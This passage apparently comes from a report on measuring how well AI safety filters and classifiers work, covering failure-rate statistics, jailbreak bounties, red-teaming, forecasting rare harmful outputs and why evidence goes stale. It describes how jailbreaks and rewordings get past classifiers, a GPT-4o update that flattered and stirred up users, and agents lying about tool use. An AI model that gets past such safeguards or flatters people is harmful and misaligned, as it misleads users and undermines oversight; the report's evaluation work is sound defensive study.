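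They did not think the aviation requirement was absurdly strict. At a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They considered each available kind of evidence, including testing, the structure of the system and good engineering practice. Combining them supported stronger claims than any one alone, but did not solve the problem.

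*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

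Less severe accidents are easier to measure. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than four million miles without an injury would support the corresponding claim about injuries. But a self-driving car could cause fewer minor injuries than a human driver and more deaths, so testers would need a reason to believe that the two rates fall together.

A developer can test an AI filter much faster than people use it, which isn't true of an aircraft or a car. A flight computer has to respond many times a second, so testing an hour of realistic operation takes about an hour. Thousands of copies of a filter can process requests at the same time, so three million tests may take only days. Butler and Finelli recognised this kind of exception. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink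 to about 16 months.

However, this mostly moves the difficulty to the tests themselves. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their paper from about 20 years earlier and acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that the main doubts would then be whether the test equipment matched reality and whether the program that marked the answers was right. Someone who runs three million tests on a filter has this problem. If the automated grader misses one type of dangerous answer, running a hundred times as many tests will not reveal it.

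They also corrected a common claim by other writers that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They had not, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. So their argument does not rule out a statistical claim about an AI filter. A developer with enough realistic requests and a trustworthy grader could probably support a claim of one failure in 10,000 ordinary harmful requests, but a claim of one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

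### Starting from earlier evidence

One reply to these results is that testers seldom start from complete ignorance, because they know how the engineers built the system and how similar systems performed. Bayesian statistics combines such prior evidence with test results. But a convenient assumption about the system can affect the conclusion more than the tests do, so conservative Bayesian methods require only a limited prior belief and assume the worst case for everything else.

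Suppose the shop's owners want to be 95% confident that the filter misses no more than one request in 10,000. Call this limit b. Before testing, they are 90% confident that it misses no more than one in a million. Call that rate ε (epsilon) and the 90% confidence θ (theta). The worst case consistent with this belief is a 90% chance that the failure rate is exactly ε and a 10% chance that it is just above b, where it is hardest to detect. After n clean tests, their confidence that the rate is no higher than b is at least:

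θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Confidence reaches 95% after about 7,500 clean tests, a quarter of the 30,000 that the rule of three requires. But this reduction depends entirely on how confident the owners were before testing. If they start at 50%, they need about 29,700 tests, almost as many as under the rule of three. If they start at 95%, the formula requires no tests.

Prior evidence therefore helps most where experience with similar systems is extensive and well recorded. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was little hard evidence about how well recommended practices work, even in safety-critical software, where people had decades of experience. AI safeguards are much newer. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, which would justify a pessimistic prior about resistance to skilled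 attackers.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Another option is stress testing, which concentrates on the conditions in which a safeguard is most likely to fail, and so finds more failures than the same number of random tests. Testers can still use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, if they know how much more often they tested each kind of request than it occurs in practice.

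Suppose one dangerous request in 1,000 mentions an obsolete industrial cleaner, and the shop's filter misses 10% of these and none of the others. The overall failure rate is one in 10,000, so a random test of 2,000 requests would probably find no failures. The owners instead make half of the 2,000 requests about obsolete cleaners and find about 100 failures. Because they tested this type 500 times as often as it occurs, they count each failure as 1/500 of a failure. That gives about 0.2 failures in 2,000 requests, which matches the true rate of one in 10,000.

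Kim and colleagues automated the search with a program that began with random versions of a mathematics problem, recorded which values led to failures, and tested those values more often in the next round. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 precisely would take about ten million random tests. In the best case, the program needed 156 times fewer tests than random sampling to reach the same precision, but in another case it needed only about four times fewer. The method worked well partly because they had a complete list of the values that could change, and nobody has such a list for the ways a person might ask for help with a weapon.

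Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often models give harmful answers. They drew answers from a less safe version of each model, then reweighted them by how likely the original model was to produce them. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

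Their results also show that a precise estimate for one question may not hold when the question is reworded. When the researchers had another model reword the questions, without trying to make harmful answers more likely, the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading hostility to foreigners, Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering the original wording harmfully, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings.

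*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate rare behaviour without access to a model's weights. The method works in stages. For example, a tester might take the most extreme tenth of a model's responses, search among similar prompts, and again keep the most extreme tenth. After three stages, the remaining responses are ones that only about one prompt in 1,000 would produce, although the tester has run only a few hundred prompts. With as few as 200 tests, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce excessively long answers.

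Length suits this method because a tester can see that one response is closer to the extreme than another. A refusal doesn't show how close the model came to answering, so the method would need a graded measure of harm. The researchers also drew the prompts from an artificial distribution they built from another model's vocabulary. They present the results as a way to compare models on equal terms, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

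### Forecasting from the worst results

Developers might also use a small test to predict what will happen at a much larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Anthropic, tried to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, even when no query had yet produced a harmful answer. They measured each query's chance of producing a particular harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. In an ordinary test, the model may refuse two queries even though one has a one in 1,000 chance of producing that answer and the other has a one in a billion chance.

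The highest chance of harm from any single query is usually greater in a larger sample, because the sample is more likely to include an unusually effective query. Jones and colleagues converted each query's chance of causing harm, p, to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries. Theory suggests that the highest score in a sample rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the sample size. Because the riskiest queries are the most informative, they fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to predict the highest score in a larger set.

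They tried this on queries about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, made from tests of 100 to 1,000, came within a factor of ten of the true highest chance 72% of the time. Forecasts for 90,000 queries made from 900 were that close 86% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This advantage is important for a safety test because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

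A factor of ten is still a wide margin. A forecast of one in 1,000 would count as accurate if the true rate were one in 100, and a company might reasonably release a model with the first failure rate but not the second. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most effective query would work more than half the time.

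Angell and colleagues later made similar forecasts using their estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. They used 30% of about 7,700 reworded questions to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, so this was much easier than forecasting from a few thousand tests to the billions of queries people send to language models each day.

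A developer can forecast misbehaviour more accurately when it is common enough to count directly. Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts of misbehaviour rates in three GPT-5 releases with the rates OpenAI later measured. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. They suggest oversampling risky conversations to detect rarer events.

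All these forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, so each of the 90,000 queries was a separate draw from the same source. An attacker who learns from each refusal might need only 50 attempts to find a query that random sampling would be unlikely to produce in a million tries.

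## Why evidence about a safeguard goes out of date

Suppose the cleaning shop's owners send 30,000 dangerous requests through their filter in January, and it blocks them all. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than one in 10,000. Before June, the chatbot's supplier might replace the underlying model, the owners might loosen the filter after complaints, someone might post a new jailbreak online, or the shop might start accepting photographs of stains. The January result would still be true of the January system, but how much of it holds in June depends on which of these changes happened, because each undermines a different part of the evidence.

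### When the model changes

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had passed OpenAI's usual release checks, which *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Staff ran automated tests, expert testers talked to the model, and a small group of users tried it in a live comparison with the old version. The automated scores looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, and it released the update because the numbers were favourable.

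One of the changes was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often prefer agreeable answers, so the live comparison may have favoured the new version partly because it was more sycophantic. A larger trial with the same measure would probably have given the same misleading result with more confidence.

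After an update like this, earlier findings about the model's behavior no longer apply unless someone confirms them again. Results for a separate filter may still hold if the filter reads only text and the new model writes much as the old one did. A probe usually has to change with the model, so its earlier results no longer apply.

Evidence that a model is dangerous usually stays valid longer than evidence that it is safe. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still relied on a trial of Claude Opus 4 in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants who used a version of the model without safeguards scored 63%, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic reasonably had not repeated the trial with the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, because it already applied its stronger safeguards to models at that level. But if the trial had shown that Opus 4 was too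 weak to help anyone, Anthropic could not have assumed the same of Opus 4.6.

### When the developer changes the safeguard

Anthropic has changed its classifiers repeatedly since May 2025 to make them harder to defeat and cheaper to run. The production version that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system, and needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of one of their intermediate designs. A classifier that uses less computing power and flags less traffic might also miss more attacks. Tests of the old classifier couldn't show whether the new one did, so the researchers paid people to attack it.

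After a developer changes a filter, the attack success rate and false positive rate measured on the old version no longer apply. The threat model still applies, and so do tests of the underlying model without any filter. The developer can also rerun the old attacks as a first check.

Frequent changes also leave fewer tests of each version. Suppose the shop's owners change their filter every month and run 10,000 tests on each version without a failure. If nothing had changed all year, they could pool the 120,000 tests and rule out a failure rate above 25 in a million. With only the December version's tests, they can rule out only rates above 300 in a million. To count the earlier tests as well, they would have to assume that none of the changes made the filter worse, which is what they were testing for.

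### When attackers learn or use changes

Evidence can also go out of date when the product hasn't changed. A record of failed attacks becomes weaker evidence over time, because people learn from failures and acquire better tools. If the fastest expert needed 30 hours to defeat a filter last year, an expert who has since practised on similar filters may need far less time. A list of known weaknesses stays useful, because a jailbreak that worked in January still works in June unless somebody has fixed it. Results for careless customers also stay accurate for longer than records of failed attacks, because these customers aren't trying to defeat the safeguard.

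Familiarity with a system also helps attackers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers who worked with the company over a long period came to know the system in depth, and so found more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. These testers could see the classifiers' scores, which an ordinary attacker cannot, but a criminal who spent a year on one product would gain some of the same advantage. A two-week test before release would not reveal what that criminal could find.

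The developer's own sales staff often decide how use of a model changes. Anthropic lets some vetted customers use its models without the classifiers, because the classifiers would obstruct legitimate biology. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 such exemptions, and Anthropic expected to grant more over time. The classifiers' blocking rates don't apply to these users. The risk they pose depends on how well Anthropic checks who they are. In November 2025, it began granting exemptions in large organisations to individual employees instead of the whole organisation.

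More ordinary changes in use, such as an influx of customers who write in Portuguese, mainly make average results out of date. The owners can recalculate the averages if they have a separate result for each language. A new feature, such as support for photographs, is harder to deal with because the owners have no earlier results on photographs that they could reweight.

### Repairing a filter after a new attack

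A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can retrain its filter to block it. In 2025, Anthropic tested how well this works, using about 16,000 prompts from its first red-teaming study. It split the prompts by date into an earlier and a later half. A language model wrote variations on the earlier attacks, and Anthropic trained a classifier on these variations. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

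A split by date is a fairer test than a random one. Red-teamers often send dozens of versions of the same attack, and a random split would put some of these in each half. The classifier could then score well by recognising near-copies of attacks it was trained on. A split by date is also more realistic, because developers have only past attacks to learn from. The result therefore shows that training on the earlier attacks also helped against later ones from the same exercise.

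However, as with any replay of old attacks, the people who wrote the later ones had no chance to look for a way around the retrained classifier. Some of them had probably also worked on the same idea before and after the dividing date, so the two halves may be more alike than this year's attacks and next year's. To find out how long a repair lasts, Anthropic would have to let the same people try new attacks on the retrained classifier. It acknowledged that some new kinds of attack would get past such repairs entirely and require a different defence.

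The repair also raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had begun to block more biology in general. Anthropic thought that training on more harmless biology would correct this. A company could not accept a rise of that size after every repair, so each time it has to retest with ordinary questions as well as attacks.

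Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though installing it could take days. These times don't include the earlier steps, when someone has to find the jailbreak, report it and persuade the company that it is serious.

### What Anthropic forecast in 2025 and found in 2026

Anthropic has reported on the same safeguards more than once, so outsiders can compare what it expected with what it later found. The February 2026 Risk Report looked back at the May 2025 forecast of how often strong universal jailbreaks would be publicly available.

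| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong universal jailbreaks that anyone could find online | Expected on at most one day in every five to ten | None known |
| Attacker finding a strong private jailbreak alone | Unlikely | Plausible, but less likely than using a public one |
| Repairs | Often possible within one to ten days | Slower than Anthropic had hoped |
| Later analysis of conversations to spot jailbreaks | One of the planned safeguards | De-emphasised |
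| Highest bounty payment | $26,000 | $45,000 |

About nine months separated the two reports, so the forecast allowed for roughly 27 to 54 days with a public jailbreak available. Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak in that time. This is fairly good evidence, because if a company looking for public jailbreaks can't find one online, an amateur probably can't either.

The count involves some judgment about which jailbreaks are "highly effective". In limited testing, most of the jailbreaks that Anthropic learned about privately seemed to make the model's answers worse, sometimes much worse. When Anthropic later proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, it noted that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe one is. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same jailbreak meant the forecast had failed that day.

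The evidence about private jailbreaks is much weaker. Anthropic pays outside firms to search hidden forums and black markets, and the firms had found no universal jailbreaks there. Anthropic acknowledged that there might be none, or that the firms might have failed to get into the right places.

According to the history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic planned four layers of protection in October 2024, including slower, more thorough classifiers that would examine conversations afterwards. By May 2025 it hoped that these could identify jailbreaks in real use and perhaps measure how often people discovered them. In February 2026 it explained that the results had not been actionable enough to make the work a priority. A bounty depends on people coming forward, and a search of black markets depends on people advertising, so neither is likely to catch someone who finds a jailbreak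 and uses it without telling anyone. The classifiers might have helped to catch such people, though deprioritising them may have been a reasonable use of staff time. The finding of "none known" therefore rests on fewer sources of information than Anthropic had planned.

The bounty, by contrast, had grown, averaging more than 100 active participants a month after May 2025. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement, receive free access to a test version of the model and try to get it to answer eight harmful biology questions. Partial successes also earn money, so people have a reason to keep trying even when a universal jailbreak seems out of reach. A bounty that stays open tests whichever classifiers are in use that month, so its results don't go out of date the way results from a single exercise before release do. Anthropic also generally runs a dedicated bounty before installing a new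 version with significant changes, but it did not explain how it decides that a change is significant.

A month with few bounty findings may still be a poor guide to what the best attackers can do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) concluded from Anthropic's next report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He also doubted that the institute was close to the limit of what is possible.

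By February, Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks it knew about. It said the fixes took "longer than we had hoped" but did not publish how long, so the delay could have been two weeks or four months. The delay matters because Anthropic's case in 2025 depended on fixing jailbreaks soon after learning of them. Anthropic observed that many of the private jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so one fix might also close gaps nobody had found. This overlap also makes it more likely that two people will independently find the same weakness, and that an attacker will be using it while the company is still fixing it.

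### Eleven months without the classifiers

In August 2026 Anthropic published another Risk Report, which changed what was known about the whole period. The company pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms those contractors used from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review.

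Anthropic went back through the transcripts with one of its models, which marked 1,197 as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of these, and nearly all the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. However, it concluded that other similar faults were now more likely to exist, and it raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

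The February report had not treated the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic was then regularly sending identical test prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google cloud services that also offer its models, to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. The same check on the contractor platforms would probably have exposed the fault within days. The review was on time and used up-to-date evidence, but its list of places to check was incomplete.

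The gap also makes the forecast harder to judge. In a footnote to both earlier reports, Anthropic said that if its output classifiers were down and harmful questions got answers, it would treat that period as similar to one in which a universal jailbreak was available, though worse. On a strict reading, almost every day between the two reports was such a period for the contractors. It would be unfair to count all these days as failures of a forecast about public jailbreaks, since the public had no access to the contractors' platforms. But the forecast covered only how hard it was to get through the classifiers, and 50,000 people did not have to go through them. Mowshowitz suggests that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that their requests had never gone through them.

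### Keeping the evidence current

A developer can list events that require new tests. In May 2025 Anthropic promised to reconsider its argument before releasing a substantially different model, putting an existing model into a new product or offering a new form of access, such as letting customers train a model further. It also promised to act within 30 days if it learned of a change that weakened the argument. Such triggers work best for changes the company makes deliberately, because it knows when they happen. They don't help if nobody recognises the event. OpenAI treated the GPT-4o update as fairly routine, and nobody seems to have noticed the setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

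For routine changes, engineers use regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of old tests to check whether something that used to work has stopped working. The shop's owners could keep their 200 dangerous requests and 1,000 ordinary questions and run them all whenever they or their supplier changed anything. This is a good way to discover that a filter is disconnected or has begun to block half the customers. It does not reveal problems that nobody has written a test for, as happened with sycophancy in GPT-4o. Software developers usually add a test for every fault they fix, and OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests after that failure.

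Attackers don't announce their progress, so evidence about them needs an expiry date, after which the developer stops relying on it unless someone has renewed it. The yearly review that Anthropic promised in 2025 seems too infrequent for this kind of evidence. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the time an expert needed to find a jailbreak rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart, and it could fall just as quickly if somebody published a good one.

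A developer should also decide in advance which results would count as warnings. Otherwise, staff who want to keep a product running can explain away each bad month. Anthropic's policy required it to specify beforehand what evidence would show that a system's risk was within the accepted range. The forecast that jailbreaks would be available one day in five to ten partly meets this requirement, but Anthropic gave no numerical threshold for considering burdensome remedies, saying only that it would do so if jailbreaks were available "far more frequently" than expected.

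The owners need to choose carefully how many failures should trigger an alarm. Suppose the shop's filter normally misses 5% of dangerous requests, and they test it with 200 new ones each month. They would expect ten failures a month. If the alarm went off at 11, chance alone would trigger it in about 42% of months, and they would soon start to ignore it. If it went off at 16, they would get a false alarm about once every two years, and if the true failure rate doubled to 10%, they would still have about an 86% chance of noticing in any given month.

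Some warning signs concern the test instead of the classifiers. Anthropic tracks how many people take part in its bounty and whether anyone is selling universal jailbreaks for more than it pays. If participation collapsed, or a criminal buyer offered $200,000 for one, a month without reports would no longer be reassuring, even though the classifiers had not changed.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

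The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, faced a similar problem with devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If the software improves with retraining, the manufacturer would have to either apply repeatedly or forgo the improvements. In December 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

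The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device have three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out how it will develop, test and install each one, including the results a new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control those risks. For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would state which scans the maker will test it on, the lowest acceptable accuracy and what happens if the retrained version falls short. A significant change outside the plan generally requires a new application.

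A developer could write a similar plan for retraining a filter on new jailbreaks. The new version might have to block 99% of a stored set of attacks, keep false positives on real traffic below 0.1% and survive a two-week bounty. The main advantage is that the developer would set the pass marks before it knows the results and before a launch date adds pressure. Outsiders could also check whether the developer had followed its plan, which is much easier than judging each new filter from scratch.

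The comparison with medicine is limited because attackers can study a safeguard and look for ways to avoid detection, whereas scanners and patients don't change in order to defeat the software. A plan for a safeguard would therefore have to include new attacks by people as well as a stored test set. It would also miss any problem its tests didn't measure. If OpenAI had agreed in advance to release any version of GPT-4o that passed its existing tests, the plan would have approved the sycophantic one.

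### Whether constant retesting is affordable

Repeating every test after every change is impractical. Anthropic's first red-teaming study took thousands of hours. A developer that adjusts its filter every week cannot run a two-week bounty before each adjustment, and delaying the adjustments to do so would leave known weaknesses open for longer.

Frequent testing can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's original policy required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and judged that the extra time had produced better tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, according to its policy history. Those tests did not cover safeguards, but a hurried red team is likely to have the same problem.

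The objection holds for the most expensive tests, but it is a much weaker argument against retesting in general because costs vary widely. Anthropic could evaluate a retrained classifier in an hour or two, so it can do that every time. It can save the bounties for major changes, as it generally does. This arrangement is risky because the people who decide which changes are major usually also want to release them. A written rule would help, such as requiring a bounty whenever the filter's design changes or its flag rate falls by more than a third.

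Automation is also making skilled attacks easier. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It was only moderately confident that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological classifiers between April and September. Anthropic can now attack each new version thoroughly without waiting for hundreds of people to try. But because it built both the attacker and the classifiers, they may share blind spots, so occasional tests by outsiders are still worth paying for.

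A small business like the cleaning shop can't hire red-teamers, but it can rerun its 1,200 questions in an afternoon and ask its supplier to announce changes to the model. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version for a few months, the shop won't need to test as often. If the owners can't afford to test again in June, they can publish the January result with its date and the versions of the model and filter they tested, so that customers don't mistake it for a current result.

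## What real use and controlled trials can show

The cleaning shop's owners need evidence from real customers to find out whether their filter has kept anyone from harm. They also need some way to estimate what those customers would have done without the filter. Retesting the filter, even every week, would not be enough.

### What counts leave out

The easiest figures to collect are counts of blocked requests, banned accounts and reported incidents, but the owners can't tell from a rise in blocked requests alone whether the filter improved or customers sent more dangerous requests. Suppose the filter blocked 100 dangerous requests in May and 200 in June. If customers sent 250 dangerous requests in each month, and an update raised the share that the filter catches from 40% to 80%, the number getting through fell from 150 to 50. If the filter caught 40% in both months and customers sent 500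 dangerous requests in June, the number getting through doubled from 150 to 300.

The count also doesn't show how many of those 200 requests the underlying chatbot would have refused anyway. Counts of banned accounts can mislead too, because one person who opens six accounts adds six to the total, and a person who moves to a competitor's chatbot looks like a success. Incident reports, including those the law requires, depend on somebody noticing the incident, and nobody noticed for about six months that Anthropic's test environments were open to the internet.

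Outsiders often lack even a rough idea of how much harm there is to reduce. Bengio and colleagues write that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

### Estimating the failures nobody found

Two separate searches can give an estimate of the number of missed failures. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check how many of the next catch are marked.

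Suppose the shop's red team finds 20 weaknesses in the filter, staff who read customers' conversations find 15, and five weaknesses are on both lists. The red team found five of the staff's 15, or a third. If it found the same share of all the weaknesses, its 20 are a third of the total:

total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The two lists contain 30 different weaknesses between them, so about 30 remain unseen.

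This calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a weakness on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. Usually it is more likely, because some weaknesses are easy for anyone to find, and this makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If both groups had mostly noticed the same obvious faults and shared ten instead of five, the formula would give a total of 30, with only five unseen. The estimate also leaves out weaknesses that neither search could find. It is too high when the searches look in different places. For example, if the red team worked in English and the staff read mostly Portuguese, they would share few findings.

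Luck also affects the estimate when the overlap is small. If there were 60 weaknesses, the lists could easily have shared three or seven of them, which would give estimates of 100 or 43. The owners should probably treat 60 as a rough minimum.

The estimate is more trustworthy when the two searches work in different ways. A developer that already has a program reading its model's answers could also study users' reactions. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, did this at OpenAI to detect and diagnose failures that nobody had anticipated. This method should work well for answers that annoy or mislead people but badly for misuse, since a person who wanted help making a poison and got it has no reason to complain.

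Another approach is to test the search on known attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic planned to run its monitoring on its bounty participants, who were attacking the model with permission. If monitors flagged 30 of 40 participants, they would be catching 75%. If they caught the same share of attackers among the public, and staff confirmed 60, the true number would be about 80. However, bounty participants have no reason to hide, so monitors probably catch a larger share of them than of criminals.

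### Ways to build a comparison

To isolate the effect of a safeguard, a company has to compare people who have it with people who don't. The simplest design compares the same product before and after the change, but other things change too. Williams and colleagues found that ChatGPT's rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusts its instructions to a model after release, which may explain some of this variation. For the kinds of misbehaviour that varied most, the change between models was larger. A modest improvement in the month after an update is therefore weak evidence that the update caused it.

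In a staged release, the company introduces the safeguard in one place first and uses the others for comparison. Suppose the shop installs a new filter on its Lisbon website in June and leaves its home website alone until September. Staff grade a random sample of conversations from each. In Lisbon, dangerous answers fall from 20 to eight per 10,000 conversations, while at home they fall from 20 to 15. Since the rate fell by five without the filter, seven is a better estimate of the filter's effect than the 12 given by a before-and-after comparison in Lisbon alone. This assumes that the Lisbon rate would otherwise have fallen by as much as the home rate, which may be wrong if the owners started in Lisbon because it had just had an unusually bad month.

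A randomised comparison needs fewer assumptions. A computer randomly assigns each account to the old filter or the new one, so apart from the filter, the two groups should differ only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how much difference chance would produce. Companies routinely test product features this way. The number of conversations required depends on how common the failure is. If one in 1,000 conversations contains a dangerous answer and the new filter halves that rate, the test would need about 47,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

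Randomisation works less well against attackers. Someone assigned to the stricter filter can open a second account and be assigned to the other group, which shifts attacks to that group and makes the stricter filter look better than it is. It is also hard to justify leaving half of all users without protection against a serious danger, though a company can still compare an old safeguard with a new one.

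### OpenAI's figures on conversations about distress

Developers have published few estimates of a safeguard's effect in real use. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut poor answers in conversations about distress by 65% to 80% compared with the version released on August 15. OpenAI counted an answer as poor if it did not fully comply with the company's written description of good behaviour for that subject.

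OpenAI also estimated how common these conversations are and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new model's answers on difficult cases with those of the older GPT-4o.

| Subject | Users showing signs in a given week | Messages showing signs | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% |
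| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% |

The clinicians' ratings are useful because they come from outside the company's automated system and also show an improvement. They can't confirm the 65% to 80% figure, since they concern a different older model and a set of hard cases. The clinicians also disagreed with each other fairly often. Their ratings matched 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins.

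The estimates from real use have several weaknesses. OpenAI published no starting rates, so a 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. It reported no comparison group of users who kept the old model during the same weeks. Around the same time, it also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which could have changed the conversations. It used the same descriptions of good behaviour to train the model and to grade it, so a mistake in the descriptions would not appear as a failure.

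Rare conversations are also hard to find. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, roughly nine in ten of the messages it flags will be false positives. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It also acknowledges that small differences in method can change the results substantially, and that later figures may not be comparable with these.

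These figures all measure ChatGPT's answers, not whether fewer people hurt themselves, which is the outcome that matters most. To estimate that, OpenAI would have to release an update to some users before others and follow what happened to both groups, with their consent and probably with help from health services.

### Checking forecasts against what happened later

A developer can make its tests more credible by using them to predict real-world rates and then publishing how accurate the predictions were. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4. They registered their hypotheses in advance, fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates and graded both with the same automated system. However, the forecasts incorporated a technical update made after the model's release, so they were not entirely free of hindsight.

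For six of nine types of forbidden content, the forecasts were closer to the real rates than estimates from OpenAI's usual hard prompts. They were no more accurate than assuming the rates would stay the same, a result that researchers can easily leave out if they choose their measure after seeing the data.

The study used the same grader for the test and for real use, so if the grader misses some kind of harmful answer in the test, it will miss it in real use too, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study also predicted how a model would behave but did not measure what a safeguard adds. A developer could measure this by taking the same old conversations and generating the next reply with the safeguard on and with it off. This would show the safeguard's effect on only a single reply, because users might write something quite different after a refusal.

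Outsiders can attempt a weaker version of this. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, generated new replies to about 100,000 conversations that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with OpenAI's private records. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tool use, as for the others. Public conversations that are mostly short chats are a poor substitute for the work people now give to agents.

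### Trials with people

A trial can also measure uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available tools. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. A computer assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group anyone was in.

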